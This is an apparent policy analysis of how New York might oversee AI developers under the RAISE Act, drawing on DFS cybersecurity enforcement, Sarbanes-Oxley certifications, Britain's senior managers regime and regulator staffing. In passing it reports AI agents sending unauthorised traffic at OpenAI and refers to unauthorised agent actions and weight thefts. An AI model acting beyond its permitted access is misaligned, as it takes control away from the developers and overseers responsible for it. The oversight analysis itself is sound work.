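Section 500.17(b) requires each firm to send DFS a statement about its compliance by 15 April every year. The 2023 amendment changed what the statement must contain and who must sign it.

| | Before the amendment | Since the amendment |
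|---|---|---|
| Statement | The firm "is in compliance" with Part 500 | The firm "materially complied" during the previous calendar year, or it did not |
| Signature | The board's chair or a senior officer | The highest-ranking executive and the CISO |
| Known weaknesses | The firm records them and its planned repairs, and keeps the records for inspection | If it did not materially comply, it tells DFS which sections it breached, how badly, and when it will finish or did finish the repairs |
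| Evidence | The firm keeps supporting records for five years | The same, and a certification must rest on enough evidence to demonstrate compliance |

Under the old wording, the statement covered the previous year but certified that the firm "is" in compliance, so a firm that closed a gap in March might have felt able to sign in April. A firm that knew it was breaking the rule had no way to say so on the form, and could either certify anyway or miss the deadline and attract attention.

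The regulation does not define material compliance. According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, DFS said when it adopted the amendment that a firm that had violated Part 500 might still be able to certify. A firm that left one former employee's account open for a weekend could probably certify, while one that had not assessed its risks for years could not. In cases between these extremes, the firm makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to decide that it complied.

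The option to acknowledge non-compliance is the best part of the amendment, because DFS can learn about a weakness while the firm is still repairing it. But the firm is giving a signed admission to the agency that could fine it. DFS must consider good faith and cooperation when it sets a penalty, though the regulation doesn't guarantee leniency to firms that admit non-compliance. If DIGIT created a similar filing for AI developers, it could get more candour by stating in advance how much an early admission would reduce a penalty.

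### The consent orders

Between 2021, when Adrienne Harris became superintendent, and October 2025, DFS reached consent orders over Part 500 with 27 entities. The fines totaled more than $144 million, according to DFS's *Superintendent Harris Secures More Than $19 Million from Auto Insurance Companies* (2025). The average was about $5.3 million per entity, but a few cryptocurrency cases that also covered money-laundering controls raised the average.

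The table lists the main orders from 2021 to November 2026, with the penalties DFS announced. A dash in the last column means no certification charge is confirmed.

| Date | Firm | Main failures | Penalty to DFS | How DFS found out | False certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Residential Mortgage Services | Did not report or fully investigate a breach | $1.5 million | Examination | Certified compliance for 2019 during the examination |
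| April 2021 | National Securities | Email accounts without MFA; unreported breaches | $3 million | Firm reported two other breaches | Yes |
| May 2021 | First Unum and Paul Revere | Missing MFA | $1.8 million | Breaches | Yes |
| June 2022 | Carnival | Missing MFA; late report | $5 million | Breaches | Yes |
| August 2022 | Robinhood Crypto | Weak cybersecurity and money-laundering controls | $30 million | Examination | Yes |
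| October 2022 | EyeMed | Shared mailbox without MFA | $4.5 million | Breach | Yes |
| May 2023 | bitFlyer USA | Inadequate risk assessment | $1.2 million | Examination | — |
| May 2023 | OneMain | Weak access controls and checks on suppliers | $4.25 million | Examination | — |
| November 2023 | First American | Known flaw exposed customers' documents | $1 million | Journalist's report | — |
| January 2024 | Genesis Global Trading | Weak cybersecurity and money-laundering controls | $8 million | Examination | — |
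| November 2024 | GEICO | Unprotected data in quoting tools | $5 million | Breaches | — |
| November 2024 | Travelers | Agents' portal without MFA | $1.2 million | Breach | — |
| January 2025 | PayPal | Unqualified staff and poor training | $2 million | Breach | — |
| August 2025 | Healthplex | Kept data it no longer needed; late report | $2 million | Breach | Yes, for 2018 to 2022 |
| October 2025 | Eight auto insurers | Unprotected data in quoting tools | $19.1 million in total | Breaches | — |
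| April 2026 | Delta Dental | Inadequate plans for responding to incidents | $2.25 million | Breach | — |
| August 2026 | Order Express | Inadequate risk assessment | $250,000 | Ransomware attack the firm reported | — |
| November 2026 | Rocket Mortgage | Seven late incident reports; missing MFA | $2 million | Examination | — |
| November 2026 | Mr. Cooper | No full risk assessment for almost four years | $4.75 million | Breach | — |

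Among the eight auto insurers, Hartford paid $3 million, Farmers $2.775 million, Liberty Mutual $2.7 million, State Auto $2.5 million, Infinity $2.25 million, Metromile $2.05 million, Midvale $2 million and Hagerty $1.85 million. The Attorney General collected another $14.2 million from the same eight companies, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Attorney General James Secures $14.2 Million from Car Insurance Companies*. News reports sometimes add the two agencies' penalties together.

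The penalties bear little relation to the number of victims. GEICO paid DFS about $43 for each of the roughly 116,000 New Yorkers whose data the hackers exposed, while Travelers paid about $300 for each of 4,000. *Attorney General James and DFS Superintendent Harris Secure $11.3 Million* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the figures. DFS considers at least fifteen other factors, including the firm's resources, its history and whether it ignored earlier examination findings.

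### How often did examiners get there first?

Thirteen of the nineteen cases in the table began with a breach or a journalist's report, and six with an examination. But in two of those six, the examiners found breaches that the firm had not reported.

DFS began a routine examination of Residential Mortgage Services in March 2020 and found an unreported breach from a year earlier, according to JD Supra. The company filed its certification of compliance for 2019 while the examination was still under way, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. DFS's examiners could see that the certification was doubtful.

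Hackers got into Rocket Mortgage employees' email accounts six times between December 2019 and August 2021. DFS learned of this only when its examiners visited in October 2021 (LaMantia, *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties*, 2026). DFS counted seven late reports in all, some more than a year late (Insurance Journal, *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations*, 2026).

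In the remaining four cases, about a fifth of the total, DFS found the weakness through an examination rather than a breach. Three of the four involved cryptocurrency firms. This count probably understates what examiners achieve, because a firm that fixes a weakness after an examination may never face a public order. DFS was checking cybersecurity in its routine examinations by 2021, according to Carlton Fields' *DFS Continues Focus on Cybersecurity*, and most of those findings stay confidential.

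At least seven of the firms reported an incident late or not at all, making this one of the most common failures in the record. Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, discovered a breach in November 2021 and told DFS in April 2022, according to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*. National Securities, a brokerage, reported two breaches properly but told DFS about two more only once an investigation was under way, according to Akin Gump's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021). From January, AI developers will also have 72 hours to report an incident, but DIGIT will have no examiners to catch a developer that, like Rocket, doesn't report one.

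The certifications did little to reveal problems either. Healthplex certified full compliance every year from 2018 to 2022 despite the gaps DFS later found. In every case in the table where DFS faulted a certification, something else had already drawn its attention to the firm, so the false certification only added a charge. The risk of that charge may still have made other firms more careful before they signed, but those firms would not appear in the table.

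The orders contain very little about the amended certification because nearly all the conduct in the table predates the first filings under the new wording, which were due in April 2024 for the year 2023. DFS has not yet tested the meaning of "materially complied" in a major public case.

### How long cases take

Residential Mortgage Services settled a year after its examination began, but recent cases have taken much longer. PayPal's took just over two years after a security analyst discovered the problem in December 2022, according to Goodwin's *New York Department of Financial Services Reaches $2,000,000 Settlement* (2025). Most others since late 2023 have taken three to five years from the breach or examination.

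Even a small firm's case can take years to resolve. Order Express, a money transmitter, suffered a ransomware attack in September 2022 that encrypted just over half of its servers. It settled for $250,000 in August 2026, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). The firm had notified DFS of the attack and was small enough to qualify for the limited exemption, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026).

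First American, a title insurer, was DFS's first enforcement target under Part 500. DFS alleged that the company found a security flaw in December 2018 and left it open, exposing millions of documents (Winston & Strawn, *NY Department of Financial Services Brings First Cybersecurity Enforcement Action*, 2020). The company contested the charges and settled in November 2023, almost five years after the alleged discovery, and an AI developer could afford to fight for at least as long.

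Firms often repair the weakness well before they settle, so customers are not necessarily at risk the whole time before the settlement. But other firms have to wait years to learn how DFS interprets its rule. If New York took four years to settle a case against an AI developer for a violation in early 2027, the order would appear in 2031 and concern models the company had long since replaced.

No firm appears in the table twice, which is mildly encouraging. At this pace, though, only the firms that settled in 2021 and 2022 have had time to break the rule again and reach a second settlement. One of them, Carnival, gave up its New York insurance licences and so left DFS's supervision.

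GEICO's case is a reason for caution because it involved repeated breaches. Hackers began taking driver's licence numbers from the company's public website in November 2020. DFS warned GEICO that the attacks were part of an industry-wide campaign. GEICO fixed the website but did not review its other systems, and hackers took most of the data through a separate tool for insurance agents. GEICO had repaired only the fault it knew about, much as OpenAI did when it wiped its agents' message board.

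### Has the rule reduced breaches?

There seems to be no convincing evidence that Part 500 has reduced breaches. DFS publicises its orders and fines, but these only measure how active the agency is. A rise in fines could mean that DFS is catching more violations or that firms are committing more.

A before-and-after comparison would not settle the question, because firms did not have to send DFS these reports before the rule existed, so the agency had no comparable earlier count. A later increase in reports might only mean that more firms were obeying the rule. The 2023 amendment also changed the definition of a reportable incident, which makes recent years hard to compare with earlier ones.

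Attackers were also becoming more active. DFS reported a 300% increase in ransomware attacks in 2020, according to Carlton Fields. Firms could have become much harder to break into during those years and still suffered more breaches. Sometimes one flaw affects many companies at once, as in 2023, when hackers exploited MOVEit, a widely used file-transfer tool. Delta Dental was among the victims, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026).

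Researchers could compare New York's firms with similar ones elsewhere, but a national insurer is unlikely to have better security in New York than in Ohio. Other regulators copied the rule, so firms outside New York had to improve too. Both effects would make the comparison understate the rule's benefit.

The 2023 amendment offers a fairer test than counting fines. It required small firms, which had been exempt, to use MFA for remote access and some other logins. With access to DFS's confidential reports, a researcher could check whether email break-ins fell at those firms compared with slightly larger ones that already needed MFA. The numbers might be too small to show an effect, and very small firms may not notice break-ins.

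The orders suggest the required controls matter. Hackers entered Travelers' agent portal with stolen passwords, and the portal did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA). But the controls have limits. In three of Rocket's six incidents, MFA was missing because of a software migration. In the other three, MFA was working, but employees approved the hackers' login requests. Mr. Cooper's attackers phoned the company's help desk, pretended to be employees and obtained temporary passwords.

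Warnings had limited effect. In February and March 2021, DFS alerted all the firms it regulates to the attacks on auto insurers. Travelers had received several industry alerts by the time hackers entered its portal in April, yet it did not notice the intrusion for more than seven months. Early reports from victims are still useful because they let a supervisor warn other firms, but each firm has to act on the warning.

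DIGIT could make its results easier to judge. Before the RAISE Act's duties change developers' behaviour, it could ask large developers how many unauthorised agent actions, weight thefts and similar events they recorded in 2026, using the same definitions for every developer. The answers would be imperfect, but without them New York will lack a baseline, as it does for Part 500.

### What a fine costs a large developer

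A developer with annualised revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, or $95,000 a minute. The maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act therefore equals about ten minutes of its revenue. Such a company would quickly take in enough to cover even DFS's largest penalties.

| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act maximum, first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
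| RAISE Act maximum, later violation | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| GEICO's penalty to DFS | $5 million | 53 minutes |
| Robinhood Crypto's penalty | $30 million | 5 hours |
| Coinbase's penalty in 2023, mainly over money-laundering controls | $50 million | 9 hours |
| All DFS penalties of every kind over five years | $575 million | 4 days |

The last figure comes from *New York financial regulator marks 15 years, cites consumer recoveries* (2026), a report by the local outlet Fingerlakes1.com. The fines would be a much larger share of sales for a company at the RAISE Act's $500 million threshold, which takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

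Revenue only gives a sense of scale. To predict whether a fine deters a violation, economists compare what the company expects to pay with what it expects to gain. In the simplest version, the fine deters if

chance of being fined × size of the fine > gain from the violation

Suppose that testing a model as the framework requires would delay its release by a week and cost the developer $10 million in profit. If the developer sees a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, its expected fine is $500,000. If it expects to pay four years later and discounts future costs by 10% a year, that expected fine is equivalent to about $340,000 today. The fine would have to be about $29 million to outweigh the $10 million gained by skipping the test. Better detection alone would not deter the developer, because even if it were certain to be caught, it would still come out $9 million ahead.

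The $10 million is hypothetical, and the calculation leaves out other costs. A public case could frighten customers, prompt lawsuits and make it harder to hire. One episode might also involve several violations, each with its own fine. Most of the firms in the table do not seem to have weighed a fine against a profit. They put off a risk assessment, lost track of a login setting during a migration or hired people who did not know the job. A bigger fine might get managers' attention, but an examiner who asked to see the risk assessment would deal with the problem more directly.

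Fines tied to revenue would at least rise as developers grow. Under the EU's DORA formula, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe about $1.4 million a day for withholding information, or about $250 million over six months.

Ordered repairs can also cost a company more than the fine. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to pay $100 million to settle DFS's case over compliance failures, as reported in Compliance Week's *All New York State Department of Financial Services articles*. Half was a penalty, and Coinbase had to spend the other half on its own compliance. DFS ordered GEICO to assess its risks across the company, run penetration tests and write a plan to fix what they revealed. DFS does not usually set a dollar amount for such work. For an AI developer, rebuilding the systems that protect its model weights could easily cost more than $1 million.

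Restricting a firm's business is an even stronger penalty. Genesis Global Trading surrendered its New York cryptocurrency licence when it settled with DFS. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue that was barred from selling for one day would lose nearly as much as the $144 million in fines that DFS collected from 27 entities. DFS has this leverage because financial firms need its permission to operate, but DIGIT will have little such leverage over AI developers.

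The Attorney General may be able to obtain some repairs through settlements. Dissent reports that her office's agreements with GEICO and Travelers required the companies to keep an inventory of private data, maintain logs and monitor their systems for suspicious activity. A settlement with an AI developer could require reliable logs of what its agents do, or a test in which outsiders try to steal its model weights. But the developer would have to agree, and a company facing a $1 million fine might prefer to pay it.

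## Does an executive's signature change conduct?

The fines in New York's AI law are small enough for a large developer to ignore, and the company, not the people who made the decision, pays them. An executive attestation puts some of the risk on a named senior figure, such as the chief executive, who signs a certification and can be punished if it is false. Part 500's version is too recent to judge, but America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, have longer records.

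### How attestation is meant to work

A chief executive who has signed a report cannot easily say later that the report was someone else's responsibility. To protect themselves, chief executives ask the people below them to sign for the parts they prepared, and those people ask the same of their own staff. Someone in this chain of "sub-certifications" who knows about a problem may refuse to sign.

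The signature should also make cases easier to prosecute. Proving that a company ran a careless safety programme could take years of argument between experts. But if an executive signed a statement that the company had run a particular test, and it had not, the company's records might quickly show that the statement was false.

### The two Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. The Act created two certifications, which the law journal comment *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-oxley Act of 2002* distinguishes. Both apply to the chief executive and chief financial officer (CFO) of companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

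| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What the executives certify | They have reviewed the report, know of nothing materially false in it, and are responsible for the controls that produce it | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances |
| Who enforces it | The SEC, in civil cases | The Justice Department, in criminal cases |
| State of mind | Carelessness can be enough | The executive must have known the report fell short |
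| Maximum penalty | Civil fines and bans from running public companies | 10 years in prison and $1 million, or 20 years and $5 million if wilful |

Lying to the SEC in a company report was already a crime before section 906, with a maximum of ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, as Washington Legal Foundation (2004) points out. Section 906 mostly added a longer prison sentence and an executive's signature. Even so, the certifications are "universally reviled by senior management", especially at smaller companies, according to Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020).

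The most useful part of section 302 makes executives take responsibility for the controls that are supposed to keep them informed. If they only had to certify that they knew of nothing false, they would have a reason to know as little as possible. Taking responsibility for the controls leaves them with less of an excuse when they aren't informed.

### What investors made of the first signatures

A month before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear to their accounts or explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of them was 14 August 2002. If investors thought a signature made accounts more trustworthy, a company's share price should have risen when its executives signed.

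*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, found no significant market reaction for those 688 companies, whether or not they certified. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem told Florida State University (2007). The SEC (2002) counted only 16 companies whose executives did not certify by the deadline. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003) reports that every company that failed to certify was already in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicised accounting trouble.

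Hirtle looked at 40 bank holding companies covered by the same order and got a different answer. Their shares gained an estimated 0.85% to 1% more than the market's movements would predict.

| Study | Companies | Share price reaction |
|---|---|---|
| *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* | 688 large companies due to certify by 14 August 2002 | None, for certifiers or non-certifiers |
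| Hirtle | 40 bank holding companies, all of which certified | Gain of 0.85% to 1% |
| *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) | Companies that certified under the SEC's order | Gain on average |
| Bai, Hu and Hsiao (2022), in *SEC Ruling, Investor Confidence and Firm Valuation* | 833 companies, of which 816 certified in the required form | Gain for those 816 |

I would put little weight on the last study.

 

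Its test statistics should mostly fall between about -2 and 2 if certification had no effect, but they average 125 with a spread of 572, which suggests a mistake in the calculation. The other disagreement is easier to explain. Outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans, so they may learn more from a sworn statement about a bank than from one about a supermarket, and a gain at 40 banks could disappear in an average of 688 companies. Hirtle found larger gains at banks that were harder for outsiders to assess. The certification-day gains were statistically significant only for banks that signed at least five days early, perhaps because the first few signatures reassured investors about the banks that had not yet signed.

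AI developers are at least as opaque as banks, so investors and customers might value their executives' signatures too. But a share price reflects only what investors believe, so all 40 banks could have signed and seen their share prices rise without changing their conduct.

### Did managers behave differently?

The evidence on conduct is thinner and less encouraging. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, compared two ways of making a company's profits look better. Managers can change an accounting estimate, for instance by assuming that more customers will pay their bills, or they can change the business itself, by cutting research or offering discounts to bring forward next quarter's sales. Accounting manipulation had increased since 1987 and fell significantly after the Act, while manipulation through changes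 to the business increased.

An executive can truthfully sign accounts that include sales made at a foolish discount, so some managers seem to have switched to this method, which the signature did not cover. But the study can't isolate the signature's effect, because the same Act also tightened the oversight of auditors and Enron's collapse had frightened companies.

Certification may also protect the executives it is supposed to expose. Section 404 of the Act requires a formal assessment of financial controls, but some companies are exempt. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. They found that exempt companies replaced their chief executives more often after the Act than before, while similar companies that had to comply replaced theirs less often. A board that can point to a completed assessment may feel less need to show that it has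 dealt with the problem.

A voluntary signature seems to be more informative than a required one. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives chose to certify were less likely to inflate their earnings. This may only mean that honest companies volunteer, in which case requiring everyone to sign would remove the signal.

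### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals and clinics, overstated its earnings by $2.7 billion. On 14 August 2002, the SEC's deadline, its executives certified a quarterly report that overstated cash by more than $300 million and total assets by about $1.5 billion. The following March, prosecutors charged Weston Smith, the company's former CFO, with false certification. The Department of Justice's *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003) describes this as probably the first such criminal charge in the country.

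Smith later said that reading about the new law's 20-year sentences made him decide to quit before signing, but Scrushy, the founder and chief executive, talked him out of it. Lower-level staff also balked at continuing the fraud in mid-2002, according to CBS News' *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted*. So the prospect of signing put pressure on the people handling the accounts, but at first it didn't stop them.

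Scrushy was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Fifteen former HealthSouth executives pleaded guilty, and all five finance chiefs who had worked for him testified against him. His lawyers blamed the finance chiefs for the fraud and argued that they had hidden it from him. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

Some of the explanation is local. Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist in the city where the trial took place, and legal experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) thought the jurors had ignored strong evidence. But the certification count also had a more general weakness. Prosecutors had to prove that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, which they already had to prove for the fraud counts, so his signature did not remove the defence of ignorance or make the case easier to prove. Lawyers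 interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* called the certification charge a variation on the basic fraud charge.

Civil cases went better. Scrushy settled with the SEC for $81 million in 2007, and a court found him liable for $2.88 billion two years later (JURIST's *Former HealthSouth CEO found liable for $2.88 billion* (2009)). Smith, who had come forward and cooperated, got 27 months in prison, the harshest sentence in the case at that point (JURIST's *HealthSouth whistle-blower sentenced to 27 months in prison, $1.5 million fine* (2005)). An AI safety manager asked to sign a sub-certification might conclude that coming forward may not protect them.

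### How rarely anyone enforces the certifications

By 2007 a federal task force on corporate fraud had convicted 1,236 people, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 CFOs. Only three of the CFOs were convicted of directly violating Sarbanes-Oxley, according to Plourd (2007). Prosecutors usually brought charges under older laws, such as those against securities fraud and conspiracy.

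The SEC has an easier job because section 302 covers carelessness as well as lies, but it seldom uses the section. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found that enforcement against the heads of S&P 500 companies was "nearly nonexistent". From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing a chief executive or CFO of breaking its certification rule (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Unflexed Muscle*, 2025). In 2023 and 2024 alone, it brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds. It has never brought a case solely over a careless certification, and most of the executives it accused of breaking the rule worked at small companies.

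The small number of cases is weak evidence that the signature makes executives careful, because the SEC kept finding false reports during those years. The SEC usually added the certification charge to a fraud case it was already bringing, and DFS has used false certifications under Part 500 in much the same way.

### Britain's named managers

The British regime deals directly with the defence that Scrushy used. Parliament created it after the financial crisis and the rigging of the Libor interest rate, when regulators struggled to hold anyone senior responsible for failures. A bank must give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities, and regulators must approve the manager before they start. Firms also certify every year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

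If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can punish the manager responsible for that area by showing that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. It does not have to show that the manager knew about the breach. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government dropped this requirement before the regime began.

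The best-known case about oversight is that of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, and services did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main IT supplier was ready to run the platform. An AI executive who accepted a safety team's assurance without asking what evidence supported it could fall short of the same standard.

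False statements can also be easier to punish when they are specific. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, approved a letter to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and misstated when they were last in contact. Emails contradicted the letter, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior jobs in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million.

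There have been few public cases against senior managers at large banks in the regime's ten years. Most firms told the PRA in a 2020 evaluation that the regime had improved behaviour, though firms have an obvious reason to say this to their supervisor. Any effect may come mainly from the statements of responsibilities, since a manager who knows they will be held responsible for a failure has a reason to ask questions early. No study has separated the regime's effect from that of other changes banks made after the financial crisis.

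In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed to make the regime cheaper. The Treasury wanted to remove the annual staff certifications from legislation and require advance approval for fewer jobs, and the regulators planned to complete a first round of simpler changes in 2026. The proposals kept named responsibilities and the duty to take reasonable steps, the parts most worth copying in an AI law.

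### SolarWinds and the trouble with security statements

Statements about security are harder to disprove than statements about cash or emails. SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. Hackers linked to Russia hid malicious code in its updates, and about 18,000 customers had received the code by the time the attack became public in December 2020.

In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security. A "Security Statement" on the company's website described strong password rules and limits on employees' access to its systems. The SEC alleged that staff had reported serious weaknesses in both for years, and that Brown had signed sub-certifications that executives relied on for the company's official filings.

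A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He threw out claims about how the company had described the attack, and about blog posts and press releases, which he considered too vague to mislead investors. The claim over the Security Statement survived because the statement made specific factual promises. SolarWinds replied that it had the practices it described, and that the SEC was treating individual lapses as proof that the practices did not exist. No court decided who was right, because the SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

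Suppose an AI developer's framework promises that only authorised staff can copy model weights, and an examiner finds six people with access they should not have. The developer could make the same reply, that its controls worked for everyone else. An executive who certified that there were no lapses would almost always be wrong, but could almost always certify "appropriate controls" truthfully, even if there were many. The signer therefore needs to say how many lapses there were.

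### Does any AI law require a signature?

Neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires an executive to sign anything about safety.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires signatures from the outside auditor and verifier instead. Its closest provision to the British regime requires the auditor to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. But its ban on false statements in transparency reports covers only those a developer makes knowingly, which would again allow Scrushy's defence that he didn't know.

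An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General every year. The statement would have had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol was insufficient even if the company followed it, and describe how the signer had checked compliance. An earlier draft made false certification perjury, but legislators removed that provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

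### What could an AI chief executive truthfully sign?

| Statement | Evidence the signer needs | What it could encourage |
|---|---|---|
| "We followed our framework" | A list of the framework's commitments, records for each, and checks by people who did not do the work | Fewer and vaguer commitments |
| "Our framework is adequate" | A stated limit on acceptable risk, an argument that the safeguards meet it, and the main objections | Friendly reviewers, and doubts that nobody writes down |
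| "Our model is safe" | Proof that the model will not contribute to a catastrophe, which nobody has | Less testing, or a narrow definition of "safe" |

"We followed our framework" is the only one of these statements that records could largely confirm. But executives who have to sign it may ask their lawyers to strip the framework of every promise that might be awkward. New York's law would not prevent this, so the statement could be true every year while the framework got weaker.

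The statement "Our framework is adequate" covers that gap, but it is an opinion. In a 2015 securities case against the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut its basis. A court might treat an AI attestation the same way. That would give executives a reason to disclose their safety staff's objections, but also a reason to discourage staff from putting them in writing.

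No executive could honestly certify without qualification that a model is safe, because tests cannot prove that it lacks a dangerous ability. A careful executive would refuse to sign, so the job would go to someone less careful. But if the law instead accepted any statement made in good faith, signing would soon become a formality.

A chief executive could truthfully sign something like this:

> During the past year the company followed its published framework in all material respects, except for the departures listed here. We also list every change that weakened a commitment, and every written safety objection we overruled, with our reasons. I am responsible for the system that brings such matters to my attention, and people independent of the teams concerned tested it this year. I believe the framework is adequate for the models we now use and sell. I attach our reasons and the strongest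 evidence against that belief.

The list of weakened commitments is meant to make a retreat visible. The sentence about the system is meant for cases like OpenAI's in May 2026, when engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's agents but did not understand it. A chief executive who signed a statement that month saying they knew of no serious problem could have been telling the truth, but under this wording they would also have had to answer for why the warning had not reached them.

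For the signature to matter, the law should punish an executive who did not take reasonable steps, and keep prison for deliberate lies. It should treat a departure the company lists more leniently than one an examiner finds. It should also stop the company from paying the executive's fine, as the FCA's rules do for British banks. Some AI executives are rich enough to ignore a fine the size of Abarca's, so a ban from senior jobs at large developers would probably worry them more. New York would need new legislation for that.

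An annual signature would also not cover most of a year's models, so the chief executive should sign again before the company releases a much more capable model or starts using one widely in-house. Somebody at DIGIT would have to pick a few entries from each list, ask for the logs and be able to understand them.

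## Staff, expertise and independence

On 21 September 2026, about fourteen weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and Spangler reports that he also teaches compliance at Fordham University's law school. His background is well suited to running an office that mostly receives documents. To examine developers, DIGIT would also need people who can read an AI agent's logs and judge whether a safety test was sound.

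### What bank supervision takes

In 2014 the Federal Reserve had dedicated teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to certain banks. The OCC and FDIC had their own staff supervising many of the same banks, so the total number of supervisors for each of those banks was higher.

A recruit at the OCC or FDIC typically needs four or five years of courses, tests and supervised work to become a commissioned examiner, who can lead an examination. To help the OCC compete for staff, Congress freed it from the ordinary federal pay scale in 1989.

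Even so, posts go unfilled. Signature Bank, a New York bank that DFS and the FDIC both supervised, failed in March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC's review of its own work found that since 2020 about 40% of its New York posts for supervising large institutions had been vacant or filled by temporary staff.

In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that its supervision division in Washington would shrink by about 30%, from roughly 500 people to 350, by the end of 2026. Most of the Federal Reserve's examiners work for its twelve regional banks, so the cut to examinations is less than 30%. The thrift district that lost nearly all its supervisors in 1983 shows what happens when staffing collapses, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a 30% cut. For New York, the one advantage of the cuts is that experienced supervisors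 may be easier to hire.

### What New York has

DFS oversees roughly 3,000 financial firms. The governor's budget for 2025–26 proposed a workforce of 1,441, with 469 people in banking and 893 in insurance, according to PEF (2025), a union for many of the state's professional staff. DFS expected 194 people to leave that year, or about one in seven. If new AI examiners left at the same rate, about 45% of them would be gone within four years, roughly the time it takes to train a bank examiner. Some of those 194 were presumably retiring, so younger recruits might stay longer. But AI examiners might also leave sooner, because they may be able to double their pay by joining a company they supervise, which few insurance examiners can do.

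For 2026–27 Hochul asked for $21.2 million for DIGIT, and the legislature approved $10.4 million, about 2% of the $506 million that the New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) lists for DFS's operations. Lawmakers may have had reasons for the cut other than doubts about AI oversight. They also dropped proposed rules for data brokers that might have given DIGIT more to do, and an office with no full-time staff until September would have struggled to spend $21 million by the following March.

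DFS has built a specialist team before. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that the department's virtual currency team tripled in size while she led it. Asrow, now acting superintendent, worked on AI at the Federal Reserve before joining DFS in 2022. The virtual currency team could offer recruits supervisory work, though, because cryptocurrency firms need a DFS licence and have to let examiners in.

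The Attorney General's AI unit can draw on a much bigger department, for which the governor's budget recommended 2,312 posts, according to the New York State Assembly's *Yellow Book* (2026). But StateScoop reports that the unit also handles privacy, cybersecurity, scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and intimate images made with AI. RAISE Act cases could easily get the lowest priority because, unlike these problems, a missing summary of internal risk has no identifiable victims to complain.

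### The research centre

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University has $55 million in funding, about $25 million from the state and about $30 million from philanthropists. More than 80 researchers from across the state will test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety frameworks there, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). The interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia, are prominent computer scientists. The centre can also use Empire AI, a $500 million computing project that the state and private partners fund.

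Academics are well suited to reviewing frameworks, which are public and can be studied without anyone's permission. A published comparison would show which developer promises the least and save DIGIT's staff a lot of reading.

The centre is probably smaller than its 80 professors make it sound, because they also teach and do their own research. If each gave the centre one day a week, that would equal 16 full-time staff.

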